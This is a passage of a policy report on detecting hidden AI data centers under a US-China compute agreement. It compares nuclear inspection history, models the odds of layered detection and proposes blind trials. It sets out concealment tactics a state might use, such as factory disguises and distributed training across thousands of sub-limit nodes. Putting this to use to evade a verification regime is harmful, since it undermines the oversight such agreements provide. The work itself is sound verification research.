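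The IAEA now has stronger powers than it had in Iraq. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that governments negotiated in the 1990s, lets inspectors visit undeclared locations. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but also of no state that tried to build or operate a secret enrichment plant or reactor while it was in force, so its ability to detect such facilities is almost untested. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the theft or diversion of the most sensitive material at declared facilities, but has no comparable figure for hidden ones.

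Inspectors may be unable to locate a site even when they know it exists. Iran announced a new enrichment plant in 2025, but in November the IAEA reported that it did not know the plant's precise location, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought it was probably in a tunnel north of the city of Isfahan. Iran Watch, which follows the country's weapons programmes, expects any future rush to build a bomb to use smaller undeclared sites because they are easier to hide.

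### How a data center differs from a nuclear plant

| Feature | Nuclear plant | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in air and soil | Uranium particles, radioactive gases | None known |
| Specialised materials | Uranium, centrifuges, reactor parts | AI chips from a few factories, with millions already sold |
| Power | Probably under 1 MW for a small centrifuge plant | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100s |
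| Civilian look-alikes | Few, and states must declare them | Ordinary data centers, factories, cryptocurrency mines |

Nuclear inspectors' largest advantage is that nuclear material leaves traces. Baker says that centrifuge plants scatter distinctive uranium particles and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Syria demolished and buried the remains of al-Kibar soon after the bombing, but inspectors still found uranium particles there in 2008. In Iran, they found particles at three undeclared locations, and the government struggled to explain them. If an owner removed the chips from a data center before inspectors arrived, they would find an empty hall with a lot of cooling. They might suspect what it had been used for, but they couldn't confirm it with a soil sample.

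Baker points out that uranium and the equipment for processing it come from many places, so factory records could account for new chips better than mine records account for uranium. Factory records would help much less with chips sold before an agreement began. Nuclear inspectors, however, can check a state's declaration against physical samples. In North Korea, the IAEA's first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, which revealed hidden activity at a known site. Compute accounting also aims to reveal hidden activity, by comparing the work an owner declares with what the chips could have done, but it has no physical residue to check.

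A data center is easier to find than a modern enrichment plant because it uses more electricity. A plant with 3,000 early centrifuges, about the size Iran planned for Fordow, probably draws less power than 1,000 H100s. The electricity a data center uses also turns into heat. Baker mentions that analysts can look for roofs where snow doesn't settle, which might also work for a data center with rooftop cooling or poor insulation. However, many factories are warm too, so a roof without snow wouldn't be enough to identify a data center.

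Civilian look-alikes largely cancel this advantage. A state has almost no peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant, so finding a secret one nearly proves a violation. Finding an unexplained data center is much weaker evidence. Teague and colleagues expect disguising a data center as an industrial facility to be easier than building one underground or underwater. An article in War on the Rocks compares missile silos, which are distinctive and stay in one place, with biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or weapons. It places large AI clusters between the two because they are big physical installations with both permitted and prohibited uses.

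In the nuclear cases, the United States, Israel and Britain were also searching for facilities in much poorer countries, with some help from defectors and dissidents. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, separates IAEA inspections, which check civilian programmes within a state, from arms control, in which rivals check each other. Iraq, Iran and Syria fall into the first category. An agreement between the United States and China would be arms control, and either country could devote far more resources to hiding a site than Syria could. AI may also change how easily sites can be hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates futures in which AI improves the tools for hiding nuclear work faster than the tools for detecting it. The range of simulated outcomes widens over time, but it depends on assumed rates of progress, not measured ones.

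### Three inspections a year or seven

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Detectors picked up many underground events, but the readings didn't always show whether the cause was a bomb or an earthquake. An AI agreement would have a similar problem if satellites and power records produced a long list of possible data centers.

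The negotiators' experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward movement first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. When the signal is weak, background vibration hides this first movement. Only one contained underground test, of 1.7 kilotons, had taken place when experts from both sides met in 1958.

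In 1958, Soviet and American experts agreed that a network of 160 to 170 stations could identify 90% of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how estimates of the number of unidentified events changed. The Soviet experts initially expected about 20 a year and the American experts about 100. After new tests, an American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that there would probably be 700 to 3,000 a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists had concluded that the number in those two countries was close to zero.

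Concealment became an issue at the same time, when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal as much as 300-fold. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet negotiators were outraged that the United States was studying how to cheat, and they argued that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. Small trials with chemical explosives supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. Governments therefore had to decide whether to sign while estimates of the reduction differed by a factor of 30.

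On-site inspections were supposed to settle the doubtful cases, but the Soviet government saw them as an opportunity for spying. The United States first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory, then for 8 to 10, and by February 1963 for seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three. The War on the Rocks article describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than calculations by seismologists.

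American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would be large enough to worry about and impossible to identify. If there were 12 such earthquakes and one secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, each inspection would have a 1 in 13 chance of finding it.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one test in one year | Chance of catching at least one if the state tests once a year for three years |
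|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 54% |
| 7 | 54% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better than random choice by starting with the most suspicious events, but they might also have gone to the right place and found nothing. The odds are much worse for a long list of buildings. If 1,000 sites looked equally likely to contain a hidden data center, seven inspections would give a 0.7% chance of visiting the right one, and three would give 0.3%. Better ways of ruling out ordinary sites would help far more than a few extra visits.

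In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a way around the deadlock. He noted that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, plus ten in the Kurils alone. The average for the whole country would stay at three a year, but the United States could use up to seven in a single year. An AI agreement could copy this by allowing more visits to places where false alarms are common and secrets are few, such as commercial industrial estates.

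The governments didn't agree on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by all nuclear states over the next three decades. They judge that by the late 1960s, seismologists could detect tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network of stations that the experts had proposed.

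## How much compute could stay hidden

A determined owner could weaken every method of finding a data center, so how much compute could stay hidden depends on how well the methods make up for one another's weaknesses. Teague and colleagues therefore recommend using them in layers. This works very well if the methods fail for unrelated reasons, but is much less effective if a single act of concealment defeats them all.

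### When several methods fail together

Suppose searchers use satellite images, electricity data, chip records and human sources, and each method would find a given hidden site half the time. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the 50% is only an illustration. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four miss the site is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that one concealment effort defeats all four methods at once. For each method still to find the site half the time overall, it must succeed 71% of the time when that effort fails, and miss 29% of the time. The chance that all four miss becomes

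0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29^4 = 30%

Every method is as good as before, but searchers miss the site five times as often. An unsuccessful search should also reassure them less. If they start with a 10% suspicion that a rival has a hidden site and then find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that should remain:

remaining suspicion = (0.1 × chance of missing) ÷ (0.1 × chance of missing + 0.9)

| Chance that one effort defeats all four methods | Chance that all four miss | Suspicion left, starting from 10% |
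|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |

A fifth method of the same quality would halve the 6% in the first row but barely change the 30% in the third row. If the methods share a weakness, searchers gain more by fixing it than by adding another method with the same weakness.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power data as independent evidence, but disguising the data center as a factory would explain both the cooling towers and the electrical load.

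An owner could also hide chips inside a known data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that declared sites don't contain hidden rooms. A secret 50 MW hall at a declared 500 MW site would add only 10% to its cooling and electricity use, well within the error of Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images. Deliveries and staff would look normal. More satellite images wouldn't help, but inspectors could find the hall by comparing the floor plan with the building or by counting the chips.

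Detection methods are most likely to fail independently when they rely on evidence the site's owner doesn't control, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales records, another country's satellite archive or a technician's decision to talk. A state that makes its own chips also controls the sales records, so the methods are more likely to fail together for a Chinese site full of Huawei chips than for a site in a country that buys all its chips from Nvidia.

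The multiplication can also underestimate the searchers' chance of detection, because they can use one method to decide where to apply another. If a source names a town, they can search a few hundred buildings instead of a whole country, and drones and thermal cameras work much better at that scale. Searchers seem to have combined human sources and satellite images this way in several of the nuclear cases.

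### Choosing which buildings to inspect

Detection methods also wrongly flag ordinary buildings. A program that scans 100,000 industrial buildings with a 1% false-positive rate would send inspectors to about 1,000 ordinary sites. At three visits a day, that would take about 11 months. For comparison, the test-ban negotiators couldn't agree on even seven inspections a year.

A flag is still useful as a first filter. Suppose the program finds hidden data centers half the time, and one of the 100,000 buildings is a hidden data center. A flagged building then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being it. If a second, independent method of the same quality also flags the building, the chance rises to about 1 in 40, and a third such method raises it to 56%. It makes sense to check satellite images and records before inspecting buildings, because they are much cheaper to check.

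Searchers therefore have to decide how many methods must agree before they send inspectors. The next table compares three rules, using the same four methods and a 1% false alarm rate for each.

| Inspect a building if | Chance of flagging the hidden site, independent methods | Chance if one effort has a 30% chance of defeating all four | Ordinary buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method flags it | 94% | 70% | 3,940 |
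| At least two flag it | 69% | 65% | 59 |
| At least three flag it | 31% | 47% | 0.4 |

Requiring two flags cuts false alarms by more than 98%. It also loses about a quarter of the detections if the methods are independent, but very few if they share a weakness, because several methods usually succeed together when the concealment fails.

The false alarm column assumes that ordinary buildings trigger each method independently, which is too optimistic. An aluminium smelter has a large substation, a steady load and a fence, so it may trigger several methods at once. If 500 of the 100,000 buildings trigger every method, inspectors will have to visit at least 500 ordinary sites under any of these rules.

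Test-ban negotiators had to deal with new earthquakes every year, but a smelter that inspectors have visited is still a smelter the next year. At 20 visits a year, inspectors could clear 59 suspicious buildings in three years, but 1,000 would take them 50 years. They would also have to revisit some buildings, since an owner could move chips into one that had already passed.

### What the published estimates rest on

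No published assessment gives a measured chance of finding a hidden data center. The table compares the assessments' main judgements and the evidence for each.

| Source | Judgement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, undisguised sites | Searchers can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Data: one program's results on known sites, and Epoch AI's database |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, hidden sites | Nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though 100,000 is difficult to conceal | Judgement |
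| Epoch AI | Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings | Data: sites whose owners weren't hiding them |
| Teague and colleagues | A running seabed site with 100,000 might escape detection, but building or servicing it would probably expose it | Calculation |
| Scher and Thiergart | Images, power data and spies would all help, but a state might generate power for 100,000 H100s in secret | Judgement |
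| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Images and public information help most when inspectors can visit suspect sites | Judgement |
| Harack and colleagues | Methods that need no cooperation can show how much a state invests in computing but can't reliably show what its computers do | Judgement |

Only two of the seven rows rest on data about real sites, and the owners of those sites weren't trying to hide them. Epoch AI's observation about cooling is the better supported of the two, because a data center has to release all its heat. But Amazon's enclosed buildings and the Lefdal mine show that an owner can keep the cooling equipment out of sight.

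The assessments broadly agree about concealment, but they often draw on one another's work. Teague and colleagues thank Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher for their input, and each of the three led or co-wrote another assessment in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten take their three-part division of the problem from Scher and colleagues and compare the policies in most of these assessments. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from five separate investigations.

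Koopmanschap and Barten's statement that nobody can rule out a hidden site doesn't mean that a state would probably succeed in hiding one. The statement would be true whether a site of 50,000 H100-equivalents had a 5% or a 95% chance of staying secret.

For an actively concealed site, Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images, aerial images and power data each to work partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000. If they are right, combining the three would hardly help at 10,000, however independent the methods are, because none of them would find the site. Searchers would have to rely on people, purchase records and intelligence, which Koopmanschap and Barten analyze least.

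### Putting numbers on a secret project

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents this proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of new chips at the factories and trace existing chips through sales records. They then move nearly all chips to data centers that both sides can audit.

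The group also estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of this system (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group assumes that the US government carries out its part competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Readers quote this estimate in their comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

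One commenter gives the group's median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is about 0.75% of the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. With that total, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. At 40% of peak speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in 19 days.

According to a reply to the commenter, the figure of 1.5 million chips does not yet account for detection, so it is closer to the number China could divert than to the number it could keep hidden for years. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, and American officials might strongly suspect a violation long before they met it.

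Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, says that the two governments could locate all but 1.5% of existing chips. That 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's own interval, so it is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

Chip smuggling provides a real-world comparison for the estimate. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 works out to between 1.4% and 8% of the world's total at the time. The top of the range for Plan A is also 1.4%.

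Hiding chips under Plan A could be harder or easier than smuggling them has been. The smugglers had several years and supplied many buyers, most of them probably ordinary businesses, while Plan A would give the United States inspectors, shared records and some Chinese cooperation. But the violator under Plan A would be a government, with more money and more control over its own territory than a smuggler has. The comparison suggests that an agreement could keep hidden chips below 1.4% only if it were enforced much better than American export controls were up to 2025.

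Plan A's interval is a structured but untested judgement about a future that may never happen. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, many team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and they remain substantially uncertain. The post lists this among the areas where further work could considerably improve the analysis.

The owner of a project this size would also have to split it across multiple sites. Even at the power use per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI projects for Microsoft's new site in Narvik, Norway, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 525 MW for the chips and servers alone, and no published assessment suggests that a state could easily hide a single site that large.

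### Training across many small sites

Dividing a project among several sites makes each one harder to recognise but slows the training. Chips that train a model together normally combine their results after every step to update the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes of data at two bytes per parameter. Sending that over a 25 gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly 11 minutes. If the computation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would spend 98% of their time waiting.

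Newer training methods avoid most of this waiting. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a later version that sends the model in parts and lets the chips keep working while the data travels. If the sites exchanged results every 100 steps, or about every 17 minutes in this example, the same connection would be fast enough.

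Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, the sites need more total computation to train an equally good model. This extra computation tends to grow with more copies and rarer exchanges. Public experiments are still small compared with the scale that matters here. Clark's example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion, but its developers trained only 20 copies at once. Any estimate of the computing wasted across thousands of sites is therefore an extrapolation.

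*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the most extreme version of this idea. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI set a registration limit of 16 H100s, which originally applied only to computing power. An evader could spread thousands of chips among small clusters, or nodes, just below that limit and connect them over the internet. Training a banned model this way was already illegal, but if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

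MIRI simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments, then closed the loophole by adding the draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters because older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed. The 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed. About 50 of them would have fit under the original limit, but only 16 fit under the new one.

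A node with less memory can hold only a smaller model. Training needs roughly 10 to 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model of about 60 to 130 billion parameters. To train a larger one, the evader would have to split each copy of the model among several nodes, which must then exchange data at every step over slow connections.

MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. The estimate comes from a post summarising a report that MIRI had not yet published, and the post gives the cost only as a ratio. An evader with a government's budget might accept twice the cost. The larger number of nodes seems more important, because MIRI expects the evader to need tens of thousands, each visited by technicians, and thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that nobody would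 report the network.

A network with many nodes would not necessarily need many people, though. Suppose a network has 31,250 nodes, five times the 6,250 needed to hold 100,000 H100s at 16 per node. If each two-person team set up one node per working day, 125 teams could finish in a year. If faults were as common as in Meta's Llama 3 training, a network with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day, which about 35 technicians could handle at two visits each per working day. Around 300 people could therefore build and maintain the network, fewer than it takes to build a single large site.

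However, each of those 300 people would know more. A team that installed 250 nodes could give inspectors 250 addresses. The evader would also need premises, power and an internet connection for every node, and a landlord or electrician might become curious about any node. A state could avoid some of this by using its own post offices, barracks and telephone exchanges.

A state that has decided to break the agreement has little reason to keep each site below 16 H100s, because that limit helps a site look legal after inspectors arrive. If the state expects no inspectors, it would choose the size at which a site looks most like its neighbours, and a site of around 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

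The next table divides 100,000 H100-equivalents among different numbers of sites. The last column shows the probability of detecting each site that would give searchers a 50% chance of finding at least one, assuming detections are independent.

| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Power at each | Chance needed per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 50% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5–7.5 MW | 3.4% |
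| 100 | 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 0.07% |
| 6,250 | 16 | 16–24 kW | 0.01% |

Splitting the compute across more sites helps the owner avoid detection only if each site becomes hard enough to find to offset the larger number of sites. Going from one site to 100 helps if it cuts the chance of finding each site by a factor of more than about 70. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings suggest that this might happen with satellite images and power data, since they expect both methods to miss a concealed site of 1,000 H100-equivalents.

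Splitting the compute across many small sites is much less likely to hide the people and purchases involved. Even one round-the-clock post at each of 100 sites would take about 500 technicians, compared with 100 to 200 operators at a single large site. The sites would also need 100 leases or building projects, 100 electrical connections and 100 sets of network equipment. Each order would look normal on its own, but a supplier that handled many of them might notice the pattern.

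An owner would probably use the same disguise, contractors and cover story at many sites, so the chances of finding each one may not be independent. If the disguise works at one site, it will probably work at the others, so 100 sites give searchers far fewer than 100 separate chances. But a single discovery would then be more valuable, since inspectors would know which disguise, supplier or type of network traffic to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers decentralised training a growing challenge for inspections of undeclared clusters, since finding one small cluster reveals only a small part of the project.

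### How much certainty an agreement needs

Even the best combination of methods in these examples could miss a hidden site, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. Panda argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* against planning for the worst case. The United States has also accepted some uncertainty in arms control. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told senators in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Under that standard, a small hidden site is tolerable if it can't change the balance of power before someone finds it.

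Verification can also work by making cheating a bad bet. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it. Cheating is a losing bet if the chance of detection is higher than

G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, searchers need a 91% chance, and if it is 100 times the loss, they need 99%. Four independent methods that each work half the time give a 94% chance together, enough to deter a state whose gain is up to 15 times its loss. With the 30% shared weakness, the chance falls to 70%, which deters cheating only up to a gain of about 2.3 times the loss.

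People who worry about small hidden projects think the gain could be enormous. If the first state to build a vastly superhuman AI could dominate its rivals, no realistic penalty would match that gain, and the chance of detection needed for deterrence would approach 100%. Along these lines, the commenter who cited the 1.5 million median argues that if a human brain does roughly as much computing as one H100, a hidden project of that size could simulate at least a million brains at once and run some of them far faster than real time. The comparison between chips and brains is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write the software.

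According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project reached the opposite conclusion, that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If searchers found such projects as quickly as agencies found the known nuclear sites, which took four years on average, they would have a 92% chance of finding this one within ten years. If half of all hidden projects were impossible to find, the chance would be 46%.

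How far a hidden project lags depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, declared data centers keep growing, and by 2029 they have roughly 100 or more times the hidden project's computing power. A reply on *Additional research for Plan A* explains that a secret project can copy new algorithms but not chips, so the plan relies on chips for progress and tightly restricts research on algorithms. The hidden project therefore starts far behind and stays behind.

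Under a halt on AI progress, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, declared data centers couldn't legally train more advanced models, so a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could slowly move ahead of everyone. The same amount of hidden compute would be much more dangerous than under an agreement that only slows progress, so a halt needs much better detection.

Letting declared computing power grow creates a different danger, because if the agreement collapsed, the owners of the extra chips could quickly use them for the research it had banned. *Additional research for Plan A* cites this criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder". The post suggests that a version of the plan could limit chips more strictly and algorithms less, which its author thinks would be easier to enforce. But with fewer declared chips, a hidden project would hold a larger share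 of the world's computing power.

Both kinds of agreement also get harder to verify over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, a Plan A-style deal has at most a few decades before someone could train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, leaving inspectors nothing distinctive to look for. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms mentioned earlier, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years. Plan A's longer timetable is plausible only if its restrictions on algorithm research succeed, and secret algorithm research may be even harder to detect than chips.

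## Tests that would narrow the estimates

The detection rates in the examples above were assumptions, and tests could replace some of them with measurements. The table lists the public evidence for each method. "Calculation" means a result worked out on paper, and "judgement" means an expert rating that isn't based on a test or calculation.

| Method | Undisguised sites | Concealed sites |
|---|---|---|
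| Satellite photographs | Tests on known sites, including Clymer's classifier | Judgement |
| Thermal satellite images | Examples at known sites, no error rates | Judgement |
| Satellite radar | No public test | Judgement |
| Drones and aircraft | Examples at known sites, no error rates | Illegal cryptocurrency mines, miss rate unknown |
| Utility records | Judgement | Illegal cryptocurrency mines, miss rate unknown |
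| Fast power meters at a known site | Simulation | Simulation |
| Sea temperature and hydrophones | Slight warming measured beside small capsules | Calculation |
| Vibration, gravity and magnetic surveys | No public test on data centers | Calculation; field experience with tunnels |
| Chip records | Estimates based on company accounts | Smuggling cases, miss rate unknown |
| Chip location checks | Calculation | Calculation |
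| Permits, purchases and payments | More than 500 planned American sites, miss rate unknown | Developers who hid only their names |
| Whistleblowers and spies | No public test | Nuclear cases, success rate unknown |
| Interception and hacking | Unknown to the public | Unknown to the public |

Fast power meters are the only method in the table with published error rates against deliberate hiding. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways an operator might disguise a training run and calculated how much extra computation the successful ones would need. They also cite an experiment on real hardware by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around the cables that power a chip. The probe distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy and withstood many but not all attempts to fool it. Anyone testing a search method could likewise list the possible disguises, try each one and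 record the extra resources it requires.

### A blind trial

In a blind trial, the searchers don't know whether there is a target or where it is. The organisers would need a hiding team that keeps a sealed list of targets and has no contact with the searchers.

Real AI data centers would be very expensive test targets. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips for one 10,000 H100-equivalent site cost $180 million. The hiding team could instead use load banks, the large electric heaters companies already use to test backup generators. Such a site needs 29 days for a run of 10^25 operations, and a 10 MW load bank would use about 7,000 MWh in that time. At $80 per MWh, the electricity would cost $560,000 per site, or $17 million for 30 sites. Buildings and cooling equipment would cost extra.

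Load banks reproduce a data center's heat and electrical load, so they would test detection by satellites, drones and power records, but not methods that depend on chip deliveries or leaks from staff. To test those methods, the organisers could add some real data centers in converted or unmarked buildings whose owners agree not to publicise them. These would also be imperfect targets, since their suppliers and workers would have no reason to keep quiet.

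Several search teams should work separately on the same targets, each using a single method, before another team combines the methods. This would show whether the methods tend to miss the same targets. If four methods each find half the targets independently, about 2 of 30 targets will escape all four. If one disguise has a 30% chance of defeating all four, about 9 will escape. A trial of 30 targets could probably distinguish these cases.

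A target should count as found only if the team names the building before a deadline and gives evidence that would persuade a panel to approve an inspection. The panel shouldn't know the answer either. Organisers should also record partial successes, such as when a team lists the right building but mistakes it for a cold store, because these show which step of the search failed.

False alarms are harder to score fairly. A team that knows an area contains ten targets will keep naming buildings until it has ten, so the organisers should keep the number secret and include areas with none. Each team could submit at most 20 buildings per area, ranked by suspicion, to reflect a limited number of inspections. Ordinary data centers outside the trial should be counted separately, because a team that names one has correctly recognised a data center but would still have sent inspectors to an innocent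 site.

Suppose ten of an area's 5,000 industrial buildings are targets, and a team picks 20 buildings, including six of the targets. Its detection rate is 60%, and it wrongly picked 14 of the 4,990 other buildings, or 0.28%. In a country with 100,000 similar buildings, the same error rate would produce 280 false alarms, which would take 14 years to check at 20 visits a year.

The organisers should then tell the hiding team how the searchers found its sites and run the trial again. A state planning a violation would practise against whatever images and records it could obtain, so the second result would be more realistic.

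### How many targets a trial needs

If searchers have a probability p of finding each target, they find all n of them with probability p^n. At 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out every value of p for which p^n is below 5%. The lowest detection rate that remains is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

Finding all 10 targets in a test supports, at 95% confidence, only a detection rate of at least 74%. Finding all of 30 supports about 90%, and finding all of 59 supports 95%. With one miss, the test needs 46 targets to support 90% and 93 to support 95%.

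| Targets | If searchers find all | If searchers find half | If searchers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% | 19% to 81% | At most 26% |
| 30 | At least 90% | 31% to 69% | At most 10% |
| 60 | At least 95% | 37% to 63% | At most 5% |

These numbers limit what a trial can contribute to deterrence. Deterring a state whose gain is ten times its loss would take a 91% detection rate, and to show that rate a method would have to find all of 32 targets. If the gain is 100 times the loss, the required rate is 99%, and the method would have to find all of 299. Nobody is likely to build that many disguised sites. A small trial could, however, show that a method performs poorly, because missing all of 10 targets would rule out a detection rate above 26%.

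The table also treats all targets as equally hard to find. Suppose the 60 targets use six disguises, ten sites each, and searchers find every site except those with the sixth disguise. They would find 83% of the sites overall, but a state that knew this would use the sixth disguise every time. The detection rate against the best disguise is therefore the relevant figure, and ten sites are too few to measure it precisely.

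Testing for false alarms is cheaper because the ordinary buildings already exist. To show that a method wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them, searchers must examine about 300 without a false alarm. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1%, they must examine about 3,000 without one.

### Field tests in arms control

Governments have run similar trials for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. In Project Cloud Gap, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department tried out inspection methods before any treaty required them. In a 1967 test, inspectors at four American weapons plants watched the dismantling of nuclear warheads, some of which were fakes. Inspectors given more access were better at judging whether warheads were genuine, but also saw more classified design information.

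Cloud Gap therefore measured the trade-off between confidence and secrecy, about which the American government had previously had only opinions. It didn't measure how well inspectors could find a hidden warhead, because they knew where to go. Its use of fakes is worth copying, because inspectors who see only genuine targets can score perfectly by approving everything.

Seismologists came closer to testing detection itself. An international group of experts in Geneva organised three worldwide trials of data exchange to prepare for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In the first, in 1984, 37 countries sent in data from 75 stations, mostly summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Analysts couldn't match many of these signals to particular events, so in the 1991 trial 34 countries exchanged full recordings as well. The third trial began in 1995 and ran continuously, and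 a data center in Arlington, Virginia, located events around the world every day.

These trials changed the estimates because earthquakes supplied thousands of test signals. Analysts could see which events the network had missed by comparing its list with those of denser local networks. By the time governments signed the treaty in 1996, they had experience operating a global network as well as calculations of what one could do. The treaty calls for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. In October 2006, with much of that network unfinished, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton. Baker counts no major failure by the treaty's monitoring system. But North Korea had announced its test in advance and made no known attempt to muffle it, so this record is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a concealed test.

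Earthquakes provide natural tests of seismic monitoring, but there is no equivalent for detecting hidden data centers. Known data centers can be used to test detection of undisguised sites, roughly as Epoch AI and Clymer used them, but someone has to build disguised sites for testing.

The organisation preparing to enforce the treaty has also rehearsed on-site inspections. In September 2008 it sent a team to the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan to search for signs of an imaginary explosion. The exercise exposed gaps in equipment and procedures, and the organisation spent the next several years fixing them. In November and December 2014 it ran a larger exercise in Jordan, using about 150 tonnes of equipment and 15 of the 17 inspection techniques the treaty allows.

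The two exercises gave a better idea of how long an inspection takes and whether the techniques work side by side. They did not produce a detection rate, because the organisers wrote the scenario and planted the clues, and two exercises would be far too few anyway. The inspectors also started with an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, the treaty's limit, because in the scenario seismic stations had already narrowed the search. China is about 9,600 times that size. As Baker points out, the treaty isn't on track to enter into force, so the team has never carried out a real inspection.

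### Six studies, ranked

A blind trial would take years to organise, but smaller studies could improve the estimates sooner. They are listed below in order of how much each could change the estimate for a large site that a state is hiding on its own territory.

| Study | What it needs | Result that favours the hider | Result that favours the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declassified judgement by an intelligence agency | A government willing to publish | The agency learned of most hidden sites only after a war or a change of government | It found most of them within two years |
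| 2. Better chip count | Chipmakers' shipment records and spot checks at owners' sites | 1% or more of chips are missing | Under 0.2% are missing |
| 3. Leak rates in large secret programmes | Historians and declassified archives, including those of rivals | Few programmes leaked to a rival | Most did |
| 4. Thermal images of industrial look-alikes | Images of several hundred buildings, by day and night | Data centers look like cold stores and factories | Few other buildings share their pattern |
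| 5. Heat and ventilation models of underground sites | Mining engineers and measurements from working sites | 10 MW disappears into a mine's normal exhaust | 10 MW stands out at most mines |
| 6. Utility-data classification with real loads | Hourly records from a cooperating utility | Smelters and chemical plants look the same as data centers | Few other customers do |

An intelligence agency's judgement comes first because intelligence might add very little to the other methods or might more than double the chance of detection. Agencies sometimes publish such judgements. In 2007, for example, the US government released the main findings of its intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme and stated its confidence in each.

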